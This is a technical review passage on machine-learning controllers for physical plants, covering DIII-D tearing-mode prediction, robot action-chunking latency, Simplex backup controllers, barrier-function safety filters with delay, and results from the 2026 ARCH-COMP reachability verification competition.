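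Four of the five models ran in under a millisecond, so faster computers would not help those experiments much. DIII-D produces new fitted temperature profiles only every 20 milliseconds. The beams reach intermediate power by switching on and off, so they need about 10 milliseconds to deliver a steady average.

### Two hundred milliseconds of warning

In a tearing mode, magnetic field lines break and reconnect, which lets heat escape. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma*, control systems based on physics calculations can detect tearing modes but are too slow to predict them accurately in real time. By the time these systems respond, the plasma's performance may already have suffered.

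PACMAN's model instead estimates the probability that a tearing mode will develop within a period the user chooses. When the probability passes 10%, one of DIII-D's microwave sources, called gyrotrons, switches from its normal task to heating the place where the tear would form. At 20%, a second one switches, and so on. A filter smooths the probability so that one bad reading does not swing the mirrors that aim the microwaves.

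Hale quotes Hiro Farre Kaga, one of PACMAN's lead developers, as saying that the model predicted the instability about 200 milliseconds ahead. The temperature profiles may be 20 milliseconds old, a typical PACMAN cycle takes another 20, and a change of mirror angle needs about 100 to affect the plasma. This leaves roughly 60 of the 200 milliseconds for the filter and for the plasma to recover. A warning of 100 milliseconds would have come too late for a mirror adjustment to work, although faster equipment might still have used it.

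*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addressed the same problem earlier. *AI Used to Control Fusion Plasma Instabilities* (2024) gives a warning time of up to 300 milliseconds for the earlier DIII-D experiments. Because this figure is a maximum, it does not mean the newer model is worse.

Successful avoidance is hard to verify because a false alarm looks the same as a prevented instability. Verifying it requires comparable discharges without the controller and counts of false and missed alarms. The PACMAN paper gives neither and refers readers to separate papers for the results. Each false alarm also takes microwave power away from its normal task.

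### Writing a safety requirement as a formula

Experiments can't cover every state a plant might reach. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a 2025 conference paper by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, explains how to state exactly what a proof would have to establish. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has studied neural networks for steering beams, aligning equipment in the Large Hadron Collider and running cooling towers.

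The paper contrasts two requirements: that a temperature should settle around 30 °C, and that it must never exceed 60 °C. If x_t is the temperature at step t, the safety requirement is

x_t ∈ X_safe for every t

where X_safe contains all temperatures up to 60 °C. Nobody can run the plant forever to check this, but sometimes a condition on a single step is enough. Suppose the equipment warms by 4 °C per step and the neural network's command f(x_t) is the number of degrees of cooling:

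x_{t+1} = x_t + 4 − f(x_t)

A plant that starts at or below 60 °C stays at or below it as long as f(x) ≥ x − 56 for every x up to 60. The network must therefore cool by at least 1 °C at 57 °C and by at least 4 °C at 60 °C. The condition must also hold between whole degrees. A network that passes tests at 57, 58, 59 and 60 °C but cools by only 3 °C at 59.5 °C lets the temperature reach 60.5 °C.

Robustness means that small input errors don't lead to an unacceptable output. If the thermometer can be wrong by half a degree, a reading of 59.5 °C may mean 60 °C, so the network must already cool by 4 °C at that reading. Stability needs a separate proof, usually with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step until the plant reaches its target. Here it could be (x − 30)². At 40 °C it falls if the network cools by more than 4 °C but less than 24 °C.

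CERN has already checked simpler properties of a neural network for a cooling tower. One was whether the network could ever command a fan speed within a given range. The researchers checked the opposite claim, that every possible input leads to a speed outside the range. A single counterexample to that claim shows that the network can command a speed within the range.

Real plants are much harder than the 4 °C example. Most verification tools for feedback loops cover only a limited number of steps, and Fink and colleagues describe finding valid Lyapunov or barrier functions for large neural networks as an open research problem. The requirement is also difficult to get right, because safety engineers, control engineers and specialists in formal proofs use different terms and may have to revise it several times before they agree. The BCOOLER team had similar trouble when it asked facility managers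 for limits they had never written down.

PACMAN's output block, like the fixed limits in BCOOLER and at Yokkaichi, guarantees only that each command stays within a permitted set. Proving that the plasma stays within a safe set would require a plasma model both accurate and simple enough to analyse, but Hale reports that detailed simulations can take days or months. Degrave and colleagues left a formal analysis of their controller's robustness to future work.

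### What people can still decide

Hale describes humans as "firmly in charge of the goals" when PACMAN runs, which is fair if "goals" is taken literally. Before a discharge, researchers choose the targets, the equipment limits, the warning thresholds and which controllers may run at each stage. During the discharge, PACMAN completes 100 cycles in the two seconds an operator might take to respond. At TCV's control rate, two seconds is enough time for 20,000 commands, and the test lasted only one second. The TCV team had also compiled the targets into the program, so nobody could change them during the test. On machines like these, official advice to keep a human in the loop can't mean having someone approve individual commands.

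Setting goals also gives people less control than it seems to, because a goal leaves many choices open. When Degrave and colleagues asked only for a steady position and current, the network removed the vertical instability by making the plasma rounder, a sensible solution that nobody had requested. Princeton Engineering (2024) notes that an AI controller's decisions can differ radically from those of traditional approaches. If people can't predict the commands, they have to rely on the limits to stop bad ones, and those limits apply to the equipment rather than to the plasma.

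People have more influence between discharges, when they can study the data and retrain or remove a model. PACMAN makes new models faster to install. The first took months, but the second took a couple of days. This speed helps researchers correct mistakes but leaves less time to find them before a model is used. At Yokkaichi, operators reviewed one controller's recommendations for six months before it moved a valve.

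### What a wrong command costs

Greenwald (2019) explains in *AI accelerates fusion energy research* that a disruption can stop the fusion reaction and damage the machine. At a research tokamak, a wrong command often ruins only the discharge, though a bad one can make repairs necessary. People stay out of the machine hall during a discharge, and the plasma contains too little fuel for a runaway reaction. Researchers can therefore try a neural network that has no safety guarantee. The same experiment would be much harder to justify at Fadhili, where a wrong command could leave hydrogen sulphide in the gas.

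Larger tokamaks will have less room for mistakes. Greenwald gives 30 milliseconds as the warning that ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, needs before a disruption. A tokamak is also harder to shut down than the heated tank, where a second valve can cut off the steam. A plasma carrying a large current has to be brought down gradually because a sudden collapse damages the machine. A backup controller would have to take over an already unstable plasma within milliseconds and keep it under control throughout the shutdown.

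## Robots with slow neural policies and the safeguards around them

The neural network that controls a tokamak's magnets has to compute each command within 50 microseconds, so its designers keep it small. Many robots now use networks with billions of parameters, which need a tenth of a second or longer. These vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction such as "fold the shirt", and compute motor commands. The robot and the objects around it keep moving in the meantime, so computing time has the same effect on the control loop as network delay, even if the computer sits inside the robot. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) therefore counts computing and communication together as one delay.

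### Computing on the robot or on a nearby server

In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open VLAs on a Jetson AGX Thor, an NVIDIA computer for robots. With optional optimisations switched off, one call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. Model size explained only 9% of the variation in call time. The slowest models produce their commands one token at a time, as a chatbot produces text, and the slowest needed 208 tokens per call. Models that refine a whole set of commands in a few steps were much faster.

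*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) estimated that π0, a widely used VLA, could run at 19 calls a second on the same computer. None of the 18 models came close to that speed in its basic configuration, so software probably accounts for much of the delay. Xu and colleagues made one model, π0.5, about seven times faster with better software, but the most effective optimisation was available for only two of the models.

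A bigger computer elsewhere in the building can respond faster than the robot's own, even with the network delay. Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, found that using a server over WiFi cut the total delay to as little as a third of the on-board delay. This also saves the robot's battery, but the robot then depends on the radio link and shares the server with other robots. In their largest test, one server handled 64 robots and met 98% of its deadlines. At that rate, a robot that makes two requests a second would miss a deadline about every 25 seconds on average, so it needs a sensible fallback.

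### Action chunks and the jerk between them

The usual way to handle slow computation is the action chunk, a sequence of typically 10 to 50 future commands that the network computes at once and the robot carries out in order. As in packetised control, the stored commands can't account for anything that happens after the network received its images.

Xu and colleagues count a model as keeping up with a robot that needs 20 commands a second if the model takes less than 50 milliseconds of computing time per command. Only 10 of the 19 configurations they tested met this standard. The test is fairly lenient, because a model that takes two seconds to compute a chunk of 50 commands passes, even though the robot carries out the last of them almost 4.5 seconds after the cameras took the images. *When to Switch* (2026) notes that the later commands in a long chunk become unreliable without new observations.

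A robot can finish a chunk of actions, stop and wait for the next one. If it moves for half a second and then waits 90 milliseconds, it spends about 15% of its time standing still. These pauses also change how the robot moves, which can put the network in situations unlike its training data.

The alternative is to compute the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. This removes the pauses, but the two chunks may not fit together. Suppose the arm has to get past an obstacle. The old chunk goes over it, while the new one, which the network computed from an earlier position, goes under it. By the time the new chunk arrives, the arm is already moving up, and switching makes it jerk downwards. Averaging the two chunks gives a gentler movement, but it sends the arm between the two paths and into the obstacle.

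### Real-time chunking

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solve this by making the new chunk continue from the old one. Their robots carried out 50 commands a second, and π0.5 computed them in chunks of 50. A new chunk took about six control periods to arrive, and the robot was certain to carry out six more commands from the old chunk while it waited. Their method, real-time chunking, therefore fixes those six commands at the start of the new chunk and has the network fill in the rest.

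The method relies on the way π0.5 builds a chunk, which starts as random numbers and becomes a plausible movement in five steps. At each step, real-time chunking pulls the draft towards the old chunk, strongly at the beginning of the chunk and less strongly further on. Let H be the length of the chunk, d the delay in control periods and s the number of commands carried out since the previous computation began. The weight on command i, counting from zero, is

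w(i) = 1 for i < d

w(i) = c·(e^c − 1)/(e − 1) for d ≤ i < H − s, with c = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1)

w(i) = 0 for i ≥ H − s

With H = 50, s = 25 and d = 6, the weight is 1 for the first six commands, 0.88 for the seventh, 0.19 for the sixteenth and almost zero for the twenty-fifth. The last 25 commands lie beyond the end of the old chunk, so it does not constrain them. Black and colleagues also had to cap the pull, because a strong pull made the chunks diverge with only five steps.

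The program estimates the next delay as the longest of the last ten. If the actual delay is longer, the robot switches from one chunk to the next at a point where the two match only loosely. A much longer delay would leave the robot with no commands.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on two-armed robots with six tasks, including making a bed, plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match. They ran 480 trials, some with an extra 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, which raised the total delay to about 11 or 16 control periods. They measured how much of a task the robot completed per unit of time. This rate did not fall with added delay under real-time chunking, while robots that paused between chunks got steadily slower. At either added delay, two versions of averaging shook the robots so badly that they triggered the robots' protective stop. Real-time chunking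 also had a clear advantage in lighting the candle, the only task that did not allow a retry.

These are good results, although each combination of task, method and delay had only ten trials. The robots used a wired local network, which accounted for only 7 of the 109 milliseconds of total delay on the stationary robots and 21 of the 139 on the mobile ones. The trials therefore show that the method tolerates a long delay, but provide little evidence about bursts of lost packets or a failed radio link. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) warns that the true delay varies with network jitter, the graphics processor's schedule and the queue of waiting commands.

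### Success rates and later methods

*Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates on 12 simulated tasks involving movements such as throwing, catching and balancing. When the robot switched directly to each new chunk, success fell from 91.5% without delay to 49.0% with a delay of four control periods. At that delay, real-time chunking reached 61.4% and the paper's own method, FreeBar, reached 68.3%. Averaging did far worse, with 3.3% at a delay of only three periods. FreeBar compares the commands in the two chunks directly and needs less computing.

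The same delays hardly affected success in simulated household tasks. With simple switching, NVIDIA's GR00T model succeeded in 68.0% of trials at one period of delay and 68.6% at three. Real-time chunking raised the success rate at three periods only to 70.0%. As with the cooling plants and the racing car, the harm from a delay depends on how much changes during it.

A robot sorting moving objects from a real conveyor belt succeeded in 57% of trials with simple switching, 73% with real-time chunking and 90% with FreeBar. With a longer interval between new chunks, FreeBar and real-time chunking tied at 77%. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that tying a new chunk to the old one makes the robot slower to react.

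Developers can also include the delay in training, which would have helped the simple one-state loop too. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA to continue from fixed commands under random delays of up to 200 milliseconds. In simulation, this worked better than their original method at delays of two periods or more. On real robots that built boxes and made espresso, the two methods performed about equally, but the new one cut the delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds. Developers have to choose the range of delays for training, and the delays from a slower network could later exceed it.

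Two other projects deal with the age of the images. *PACT-VLA* (2026) computes several candidate chunks and uses newer images to choose one just before the robot needs it. On three real tasks, its success rate was 82%, compared with 60% for simple switching. *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts both the robot's position and the scene at the moment the chunk begins, because correcting only for the robot's own movement ignores anything else that has moved.

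These methods make robots move more smoothly and succeed more often, but none of them guarantees that a robot won't hit someone.

### Four ways to connect a language model to a plant

In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey the use of language models, including VLAs, in control loops. They distinguish four roles for these models and argue that guarantees weaken as the model gets closer to the motors.

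| Role of the model | What it produces | Example | What can still be guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | A goal or state estimate in a form the controller can use | Translating an instruction into a formal specification | The most, especially if engineers verify the result before use |
| Supervisor | Targets, limits or controller settings | LanguageMPC, which adjusts a car's predictive controller | Stability of the controller underneath |
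| Planner | A series of smaller tasks | SayCan, which chooses among skills the robot can perform | Stability of the controller underneath |
| Controller in the loop | Motor commands | RT-2, an early VLA | Very little without an outside safeguard |

They also compare a language model to a poor network connection. A slow call to the model acts like network delay, a failed call like a lost packet, and tokenized output like coarse rounding. If a call to a supervisor fails, the controller can keep its previous settings. For example, a chiller can keep its last temperature target.

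Plausible but wrong output fits the comparison less well. Du and Chan treat it as a disturbance of limited size, which a stable controller can absorb. They call this a design template rather than a theorem, and it depends mostly on the assumption that the disturbance is limited. Nothing inside a language model limits how wrong its output can be, so the limit has to come from outside, for example from a permitted range for each setting. Even with such a limit, a robot arm can remain stable while carrying out a dangerous plan.

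Du and Chan favour the supervisor role for current systems. That is sound advice for a chemical plant with a working controller, but there is no conventional controller for folding shirts that a neural network could supervise. A shirt-folding robot therefore needs safeguards that work whatever its neural network commands.

### The Simplex design: a backup controller and a monitor

One safeguard is to keep a trusted controller ready to take over. Sha and colleagues proposed this arrangement, called Simplex, in 1994 so that engineers could safely test complex new controllers. It consists of a high-performance controller that doesn't have to be trusted, a simple trusted backup, and a monitor that switches control of the plant between them.

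The monitor needs the recoverable region, which is the set of all states from which the backup controller can still bring the plant back. For example, suppose the plant is x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k) and the actuator is limited to |u(k)| ≤ 1. Without control, the deviation grows by 0.2·|x| per period, so the backup controller can reduce it only if 0.2·|x| < 1, which makes the recoverable region |x| < 5.

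A monitor that waits for the state to leave this region acts too late. At x = 4.9, a single bad command of +1 takes the state to 6.88, and no controller can bring it back. The monitor has to switch while the state would still be recoverable after the worst possible next command. This requires 1.2·|x| + 1 < 5, so it has to switch by |x| = 3.33. If a delay in the monitor's own loop makes the switch take effect one period late, the learned controller can issue two bad commands, and the limit falls to 1.94.

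For plants with several state variables, engineers often approximate the recoverable region by an ellipsoid, the set of states x with xᵀPx < 1. The matrix P comes from an analysis of the plant under the backup controller, so the learned controller's size and training don't affect it.

### Simplex on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built this design for neural network controllers and tested it on two machines. They distrust both the neural network's output and the software it runs on. That software is usually Linux with large libraries, which makes the network's timing irregular and gives attackers many ways to break in.

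The researchers therefore divided a single chip into two isolated parts with a hypervisor, a small program that gives each part its own processors and memory. The neural network runs in one part, under Linux. The other, trusted part contains the monitor and the backup controller, and only it can operate the motors. The network sends its commands through shared memory, and the trusted part accepts or rejects them. If Linux crashes or an attacker takes it over, the trusted part still controls the motors. Three of the researchers have ties to Accelerat, the company that sells the hypervisor.

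The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that has to stay balanced on the end of a rotating arm. Its neural network had 769 parameters and learned in a simulator. The control period was 4 milliseconds. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculated xᵀPx, switching to the backup controller when the value reached 1 and returning control to the neural network only when it had fallen below 0.1. In the published test, someone pushed the pendulum and the neural network made things worse. The monitor switched to the backup controller, which steadied the rod, and the neural network then took control again.

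The monitor also checks whether the neural network has delivered a fresh command. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip between the two parts, including the neural network's computing time, took 3.98 milliseconds, leaving 0.02 milliseconds to spare in the 4-millisecond control period. Because 10,000 control periods last only 40 seconds, late commands seem likely over a full day, and the backup controller would probably have to cover for them.

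The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove down a corridor using a LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances. The trusted side defined three zones around obstacles. In the outer two, it limited the speed to 1.5 and 1 metre per second. In the innermost zone it stopped the rover, and a person had to confirm before the neural network could drive again. Nesti and colleagues set the distances by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. They report three tests of the safeguard:

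- They commanded the rover to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second. It stopped in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it. The trusted side ordered a stop within one control period of 100 milliseconds.
- They simulated an attack that doubled the neural network's speed commands. The rover swerved more but finished the course without a collision, because the zones limited its speed.

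The side zones have a weakness because they depend on a speed limit in the untrusted software. Nesti and colleagues kept the zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this safe because the neural network can't command more than 1 metre per second, but their simulated attack removed that limit. The trusted side should enforce any limit that its safety depends on.

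### A safety filter on every command

Simplex replaces the learned controller completely when something goes wrong. A safety filter leaves it in charge and alters each command as little as necessary. It uses a barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. To keep the plant inside, the filter limits how fast h can fall:

dh/dt ≥ −ω·h

The constant ω limits how quickly the plant can approach the edge. If h falls as fast as the condition permits, then h(t) = h(0)·e^(−ωt), which approaches zero but never crosses it. If h falls more slowly, it stays above this curve.

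In every control period, the filter looks for the command u that minimises (u − proposal)², where the proposal is the neural network's output, among all commands that meet the barrier condition and the actuator's limits. Zhao, Lee and colleagues explain in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) that the condition is linear in u for a large class of plants. This makes the optimisation small enough to repeat in every period.

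Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at speed v, is a distance p away and can brake at b = 4 m/s². Using h = p would be a mistake. A robot that is 10 centimetres from the wall at 2 m/s hasn't hit it yet, but it can no longer avoid it. The barrier function has to subtract the braking distance:

h = p − v²/(2b)

If a is the robot's acceleration, then h changes at the rate −v − v·a/b. Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for a gives

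a ≤ −b + b·ω·h/v

At the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the filter requires full braking. Further inside the set, it allows higher acceleration. With v = 2 m/s, p = 1 m and ω = 2 per second, h is 0.5 and the acceleration limit is −2 m/s². If the neural network commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter makes the robot brake at 2 m/s². If the network commands braking at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing.

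Yu and colleagues use this mathematics in FreeBar, but its "barrier" only keeps a new chunk close to the old one. They state that it isn't a formal safety guarantee.

### The same filter with a delay

At 2 m/s, the robot needs 2²/(2·4) = 0.5 m to stop if it decelerates at 4 m/s². If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the measurement, it first travels another 0.4 m at full speed, so it needs 0.9 m in total. A filter that ignores the delay would brake only when the measured distance to the wall is 0.5 m. The robot would then have 0.1 m left when the brakes respond, and it would hit the wall at about 1.8 m/s.

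A cautious setting can hide this error. With ω = 2, the filter starts to slow the robot 1.5 m from the wall. In a simulation of the equations above with the 0.2-second delay, the robot stops about 7 centimetres short of the wall. With ω = 10, the filter starts at 0.7 m, and the robot hits the wall at about 1.5 m/s. The cautious filter would pass a test at this approach speed even though its barrier function is wrong, but with a half-second delay it would fail too.

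The remedy is to include the longest expected delay τ in the barrier function:

h = p − v·τ − v²/(2b)

This gives the correct 0.9 m as long as the robot doesn't speed up during the delay. If earlier commands are still accelerating it at 2 m/s², it reaches 2.4 m/s before the brakes respond and needs 1.16 m to stop. The filter should therefore account for commands already on their way, which it can do by keeping a record of them. Lost packets make the problem harder, and proofs that allow for them often guarantee only a probability of staying safe.

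The delay in this calculation is the filter's own, so it excludes the time the VLA needs to compute a chunk if the filter runs beside the motors and has its own distance sensor. If the filter runs on the same server as the VLA, the delay includes the whole trip to the server and back. The filter also has to check each command just before the robot carries it out, because a chunk that was safe when it arrived may not be safe half a second later if someone has stepped in front of the robot.

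### Wrong models and faulty sensors

Both safeguards rely on a model of the plant. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 1 m to stop instead of 0.5 m, or 1.4 m including the delay. Engineers usually design for the worst floor the robot will meet. Nesti and colleagues did something similar for the pendulum. They varied the parameters of its model by 5%, sampled states along the edge of the ellipsoid, and found that the backup controller could recover from all of them. They acknowledge that sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

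They also left out the prediction of the next state, although they say a stability guarantee requires it. Their reasons were that the computer had little time to spare, the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Omitting the prediction is probably good enough for a laboratory pendulum, but in the one-state plant above it could allow a single bad command to push the state beyond recovery.

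Faulty sensors are harder to guard against, because a filter given a wrong distance makes a wrong decision even when its calculations are correct. On the rover, the trusted side used only the LiDAR, since cameras measure distance less accurately and depend on the lighting. A stray reading that is too short causes an unnecessary but safe stop, while one that is too long could cause a collision. Nesti and colleagues expect overlong readings only from a broken or deceived sensor and recommend a separate check for them, which they didn't build. The neural network got its distances from the same LiDAR, so a failure would have given both controllers wrong distances.

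### Too much caution and too much switching

A safeguard that intervenes too often makes the robot useless, and people may then weaken it, as with the rover's side zones. Zhao and colleagues partly blame a fixed ω, which engineers choose by hand and which may not suit the controller. They train a second neural network alongside the controller to adjust this part of the condition. The adjustment always vanishes at h = 0, so it can change how closely the robot approaches the edge but cannot let the robot cross it. Their controller also meets the condition by construction and doesn't need a separate optimisation in every period.

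The controller provably stays in the safe set if the barrier function is valid and the model is exact, but the proof doesn't cover delay. All the tests were simulations. Training without delay might also favour late, hard braking, like that of the filter with ω = 10.

Alternating between two controllers can also make a system unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own, just as a varying delay can upset a loop that tolerates each constant delay. This is why Nesti and colleagues used two thresholds for the pendulum. If control had returned to the neural network as soon as xᵀPx fell below 1, a small disturbance could have made the system switch back and forth rapidly. On the rover, requiring human confirmation after a stop also prevents rapid switching. A robot that uses chunks should also discard the old chunk after a takeover, because those commands continue a movement that the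 backup controller has interrupted.

Interventions can also put the neural network in situations that were rare in its training. A VLA trained on uninterrupted movements has had little training on an arm that a filter has slowed partway through a movement, so its next chunk may be worse than usual. The safeguard still keeps the arm within its limits, but the robot may fail at its task or get stuck. Including the filter in training should reduce this problem, which is another advantage of Zhao and colleagues' approach.

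The rover and the pendulum also had safety requirements that were easy to write down. A robot that folds shirts or makes coffee has to touch things, so "never make contact" is useless as a rule. Engineers can limit its speed, force and working area, which robot safety standards also cover. These limits can prevent the robot from hitting someone hard, but not from slowly pouring hot coffee on them. A barrier function to prevent that would need the positions of the cup, the coffee and the person, which would probably come from another neural network.

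## Computing every reachable state: the 2026 verification competition

A backup controller or a safety filter lets engineers use a neural network that nobody has verified. The alternative is to prove that the network itself keeps the plant safe. Simulations can't prove this. Even if 1,000 runs from random starting states all stay safe, up to 0.3% of starting states could plausibly lead to a failure. Reachability analysis calculates the set of all states the plant can reach from a range of starting states. If that set contains no unsafe state, the controller is safe from every starting state in the range, provided the plant model is right.

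Tools can rarely compute the reachable set exactly, so they compute an enclosure, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain it. As Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, a tool reports "proven" if the enclosure avoids all unsafe states, because the plant then avoids them too. It reports "unknown" if the enclosure touches an unsafe state, because either the plant is unsafe or the enclosure is too large.

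### One control period at a time

For each control period, a tool computes a set containing every command the neural network could give for the current set of states. It then applies the plant's equations to both sets to get the next set of states, and repeats this until the end of the run. The hard part is keeping the computed sets from growing much faster than the set of states the plant can actually reach.

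The one-state plant from earlier, x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k), shows the problem. Suppose a neural network has learned the rule u = −x and the starting states range from −1 to 1, so the commands do too. A tool that treats x and u as unrelated has to allow for x = 1 and u = 1 together, so it gets the enclosure [−2.2, 2.2]. But when x is 1, the network gives the command −1. The true next state is 1.2x − x = 0.2x, which lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. The tool's enclosure grows by a factor of 2.2 every period and reaches ±51.5 after five, while the true set shrinks to about ±0.0003.

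The remedy is to track how the command depends on the state. A tool can write the state as x = α, where α is an unknown number between −1 and 1, and the command as u = −α. The plant equation then gives 1.2α − α = 0.2α, which is exact. Xie and Alanwar use polynomial zonotopes, which are sets that describe every state variable as a polynomial in shared unknowns like α.

A real network is nonlinear, so the link is only approximate. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. Two of them can compute −x as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). For inputs between −1 and 1, a common approximation places ReLU(z) between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. With this approximation for both neurons, the command is −x plus an error of up to 0.5 either way, and the next state lies in [−0.7, 0.7]. This range is 3.5 times as wide as the true one but still narrower than the starting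 set, so the tool can prove that the plant stays within ±1 forever.

### Splitting, and other ways to keep the enclosure small

When an enclosure grows too large, the tool can split the starting set and analyse each piece separately. In the example, splitting at zero makes the result exact, because each ReLU neuron stays either on or off throughout each half. Splitting improves even the careless method, whose enclosure after one period is [−0.4, 0.4] with ten equal pieces and [−0.22, 0.22] with 100. But the number of pieces multiplies with every state variable, so ten pieces per variable means a trillion pieces for a plant with 12 variables.

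The shape of the enclosure also affects how much it overestimates the true set. If a tool stores every set as an upright box, a square set turned by 45 degrees needs a box with twice its area. After ten turns, the box has 1,024 times the area of the true set. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) call this growth the wrapping effect in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*. They found that it also appears when a tool for neural networks and a tool for plants pass plain ranges to each other, even if each tool is precise by itself.

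Their own method treats the whole loop as one function of the starting state. If the loop can't amplify the difference between two starting states by more than a known factor, a few simulated runs limit where the states between them can end up. In the example, the factor for one period is 0.2. Runs from −1 and 1 end at −0.2 and 0.2, and no state in between can end up outside that range. The method needs no access to the network's internals, but if the factor is set too low, the enclosure would leave out states the system can reach.

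Nonlinear plant equations also cause errors. Most tools replace them with Taylor polynomials, which are very accurate near one point but can be useless further away. Xie and Alanwar give the example of 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. With polynomials of degree ten, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times too wide, and higher degrees make it worse. A Chebyshev polynomial, which fits the whole interval rather than just its centre, gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true one. The difference is largest for wide sets and for functions that change sharply, such as a smooth switch between two control modes. It disappears if the plant's equations are already polynomials.

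### Four tools and twelve tasks

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify control systems. Its category for neural network controllers ran for the eighth time in 2026. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe it as a friendly competition that doesn't rank the tools. Every tool ran on the same 64-core server. A sister competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), covers networks in isolation, for example whether a network still classifies an image correctly after someone adds noise. That takes a single pass through the network, whereas in a control loop each output affects the network's next input.

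Four tools took part:

- CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes. It first simulates random runs to look for a violation and attempts a proof only if it finds none.
- CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, puts straight-line bounds on the network's output, combines them with Taylor models of the plant, and analyses many pieces of the starting set in parallel.
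- immrax, from Georgia Tech, works with intervals and polytopes (sets with flat faces). It assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of once per control period.
- JuliaReach, from universities in Denmark, Uruguay and Mexico, combines Taylor models for the plant with zonotopes for the network.

The twelve tasks were the same as in 2025. Some have several versions, and the table shows a selection. A time means the tool proved the requirement, and a dash means Sasaki and colleagues list no result.

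| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax (continuous updates) | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | Requirement fails | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Unknown | 67 s | – | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | Unknown |
| Navigation, ordinary controller | 412 s | 135 s | – | Not proved |
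| Navigation, robustly trained controller | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | – | – | Unknown |

The verdicts hardly changed from 2025. The biggest improvement was in speed. JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum with the "less robust" controller from 40 minutes to 14. The "more robust" controller violated its requirement, but it had to keep the pendulum within narrower limits.

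### Cruise control and collision avoidance

All four tools verified the cruise control task. In this task, one car follows another at about 30 metres per second when the car in front suddenly brakes. The network, which has five layers of 20 neurons, updates the following car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed.

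This requirement is fairly easy to meet, because the gap starts at 79 to 100 metres and the rule requires only about 52. After five seconds, the car in front is still moving at about 23 metres per second and braking, so the proof does not establish that the following car can stop safely behind it.

VerticalCAS, a simplified collision avoidance system for aircraft, had mixed results. Once a second, it advises the pilot to climb, to descend, or to avoid one or the other. Its previous advice determines which of nine small networks it uses. In the competition, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another one and descends towards it. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds, whichever of a few permitted accelerations the pilot chooses.

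The tools simplified this by assuming that the pilot either always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Fails |
| 25.5 ft/s | Fails | Fails |
| 28.5 ft/s | Fails | Fails |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight cases, and JuliaReach agreed on the four with middle acceleration. Even the proofs for the worst acceleration don't establish the full requirement, because the acceleration that is worst for the next second may lead to better advice later. A different sequence of accelerations could be more dangerous.

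The failures at the two highest speeds reveal a flaw in the requirement, because no advice could have met it. The strongest upward acceleration on the list is a third of gravity. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the other one, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and accelerates upward at that rate from the first moment, the vertical gap still shrinks to 99.5 feet after two seconds. Breaking the requirement is not the same as a near collision, since the aircraft still have at least 15 seconds before they come close horizontally.

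### Quadrotor, navigation and docking

The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has 12 state variables and must climb to a height of about 1 and stay there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the starting range of each of six variables to a hundredth of its size, leaving a trillionth of the original starting set.

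CORA probably lost less information here because its sets are more flexible, but it failed on the double pendulum, which CROWN-Reach verified using 225 pieces. An engineer with a new plant would do well to try several tools.

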